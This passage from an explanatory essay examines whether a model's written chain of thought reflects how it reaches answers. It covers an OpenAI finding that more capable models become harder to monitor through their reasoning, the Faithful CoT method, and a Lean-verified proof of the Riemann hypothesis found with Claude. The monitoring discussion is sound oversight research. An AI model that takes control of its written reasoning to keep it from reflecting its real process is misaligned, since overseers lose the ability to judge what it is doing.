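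The written layer may become less informative even if nobody changes the design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI treats its measures of both abilities as imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. This fits Jia and Mu's results, because more tasks are easy for a more capable model, and on easy tasks the written reasoning contributes less to the answer.

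### A text that a machine checks

One way to ensure that written reasoning causes an answer is to have a separate program execute it. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program and an ordinary interpreter runs it to get the answer. The program's steps then cause the answer by design, but they don't explain why the model wrote those steps rather than others. The method also doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into a program.

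Formal proof takes this furthest. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The code first introduces two propositions, `p` and `q`, and an assumed proof `h` of "p and q". The claim, "q and p", is between the last single colon and the `:=`. The rest is the proof, which takes the second half of `h` and then the first. The checker would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because it has a proof of `p` where a proof of `q` is needed. The result doesn't depend on what `p` and `q` are about, and renaming them consistently wouldn't change it.

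On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

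The certificate rests on four criteria, which divide much as Smith's two conditions do. The first is that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. No checker can establish this, because it would also accept a valid proof of a different statement, so experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. The other three are that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. Machines can establish these from the form of the text alone.

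Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend using several checkers because any one may have a bug, and that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

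The proof therefore meets both conditions as far as the checker's verdict is concerned. Its theorems state things that are true or false, and the checker accepts the final theorem because of the steps that lead to it. Without a lemma that the argument needs, the checker would reject the proof. A few parts may not be essential. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, mentions a report that 204 of the files are never used. According to the map, every file except the main one is imported by another, though some may still contain definitions that nothing uses.

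People can read any single line of the proof but may still be unable to follow it as a whole, as with the decision tree with a million branches. Two short files contain the full claim, and the other 175,185 contain the argument. The map's creator had to use a program that assigns each file a likely area of mathematics based on the names in it, and its labels match a language model's only about half the time. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof.

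A finished proof doesn't have to contain the knowledge used to find it, just as a list of the moves in a chess game doesn't record how the winner chose them. That knowledge includes which lemmas are worth trying and when to give up on an approach. In this case, some of it was Alpöge's, and some was presumably in Claude's weights and in the working Claude wrote along the way.

Readers use a model's ordinary written reasoning to judge what the model is doing, so it matters a great deal whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. This doesn't affect whether the Lean proof is valid, because the checkers would have accepted the same 17 million lines from any source. Their acceptance establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true but gives almost no information about how Claude helped to prove it.
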